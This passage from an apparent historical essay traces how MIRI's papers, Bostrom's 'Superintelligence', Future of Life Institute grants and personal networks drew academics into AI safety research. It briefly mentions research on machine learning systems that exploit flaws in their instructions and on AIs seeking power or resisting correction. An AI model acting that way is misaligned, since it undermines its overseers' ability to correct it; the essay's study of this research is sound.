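Several later developments could have attracted academics without the institute's papers. The most obvious is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) describes it as highly influential and says that several prominent scientists and engineers expressed concern about AI after it came out. Bostrom was an Oxford professor and the book treated the whole argument at length, so it was much easier to recommend than a collection of chapters and web documents.

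Bostrom's book can't explain why the nine academics in the first table became interested, because all of them were involved by 2012. It is a much better explanation for the later philosophers' interest, but the book itself drew on the institute's work. Bostrom cited both of the institute's review chapters and thanked Salamon, Shulman and Yudkowsky for discussions and Muehlhauser for detailed comments. He also thanked most of the nine academics. Through the book, the papers' ideas may have reached thousands of readers who never saw the originals.

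In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter, signed by many AI experts, in favour of research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then gave $10 million. The institute issued *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* for academics who wanted to apply for the money. Much of it is about unemployment, driverless cars, autonomous weapons and software verification, which a computer scientist or economist could work on without believing in an intelligence explosion.

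The second half of the survey covers long-term problems that MIRI worked on, including how to keep an AI's goals stable and how to design one that lets people correct it. The Future of Life Institute presented the survey as a continuation of the AAAI panel's work and similar projects, but it also thanked MIRI for its technical agenda and Muehlhauser for a list of strategic research projects. It called Bostrom's book "excellent and seminal". MIRI had therefore helped decide what the first large grants might pay for, mainly through its mathematical agenda and Muehlhauser's list of questions.

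Grant money also makes motives harder to judge. An academic who began publishing on AI safety in 2016 might have wanted to do so for years but lacked the funds, or might have taken up the subject because grants were available. It would help to know how many recipients kept working on the subject after their grants ran out.

Historians of the field put more weight on the spread of AI. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics became substantially more formal from the mid-2010s, as people began to use AI systems in practice. It traces the original ideas of AI safety to *Superintelligence* and a 2008 work by Yudkowsky, presumably his Oxford chapter on AI risk. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) cites both old worries about a singularity and the recent use of machine learning in critical infrastructure as motives.

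*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also starts with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then credits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) with turning their concerns into a technical programme. Dario Amodei, who had questioned MIRI about its strategy alongside Karnofsky in 2013, co-wrote the 2016 paper. It covers machine learning systems that exploit flaws in their instructions or cause damage as a side effect. Graduate students could test these problems on a computer right away, which they could not do with an intelligence explosion.

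MIRI's mathematical workshops may also have attracted academics. Muehlhauser believed that this kind of research got more traction with academics, and the Future of Life Institute's survey and later work by philosophers lend his view some support. Thorstad's 2026 article cites "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", a 2015 paper on MIRI's website by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. But he mentions it only as an exception, since most attempts to prove that AIs would seek power build on a different model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

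Personal networks probably helped. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a close-knit group that had its own jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation. Chalmers's invitation, Price's taxi ride and Hibbard's prize all fit that description. Outsiders who distrusted the group, or had never met its members, would have needed a published paper more.

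*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that sensational news stories based on science fiction deterred some academics from taking up the subject. It also says that no technical research agenda known to its authors discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. A decade after the institute began trying to move its arguments into the academic literature, *ARCHES* still described much of the thinking on the subject as informal and non-technical.

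### What would have happened anyway

All nine academics in the first table took up the subject. The table leaves out everyone who read one of the institute's papers and didn't pursue the subject, so it can't show how often outreach worked. We also can't compare the institute with one that made the same arguments in the same years but published nothing, because none existed.

Before 2010, the institute had only three peer-reviewed chapters, but it had already attracted Chalmers's interest, provoked several replies from Hibbard and been cited in the standard AI textbook. It could clearly reach some academics without many publications. Those academics may have been the easiest to interest, however, and papers might have been more useful for reaching the rest.

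Eric Horvitz co-chaired the AAAI panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion in 2009 and recommended reassuring the public. In 2026 he co-wrote a paper with Chan, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and others. They argued that governments should urgently prepare for an intelligence explosion, although they were unsure whether one would happen.

Their reasons came mostly from recent events, which no argument made in 2012 could have cited. AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

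The panel's report may not have matched Horvitz's own opinion, and he may have changed his mind well before 2026. But he had encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion early and in detail, and the case he eventually put his name to was based on what AI systems had begun to do. If many other computer scientists were like him, better papers in 2010 would have persuaded few of them. Such papers might have done more to persuade philosophers, who are used to taking an argument seriously before there is much evidence for its conclusion.
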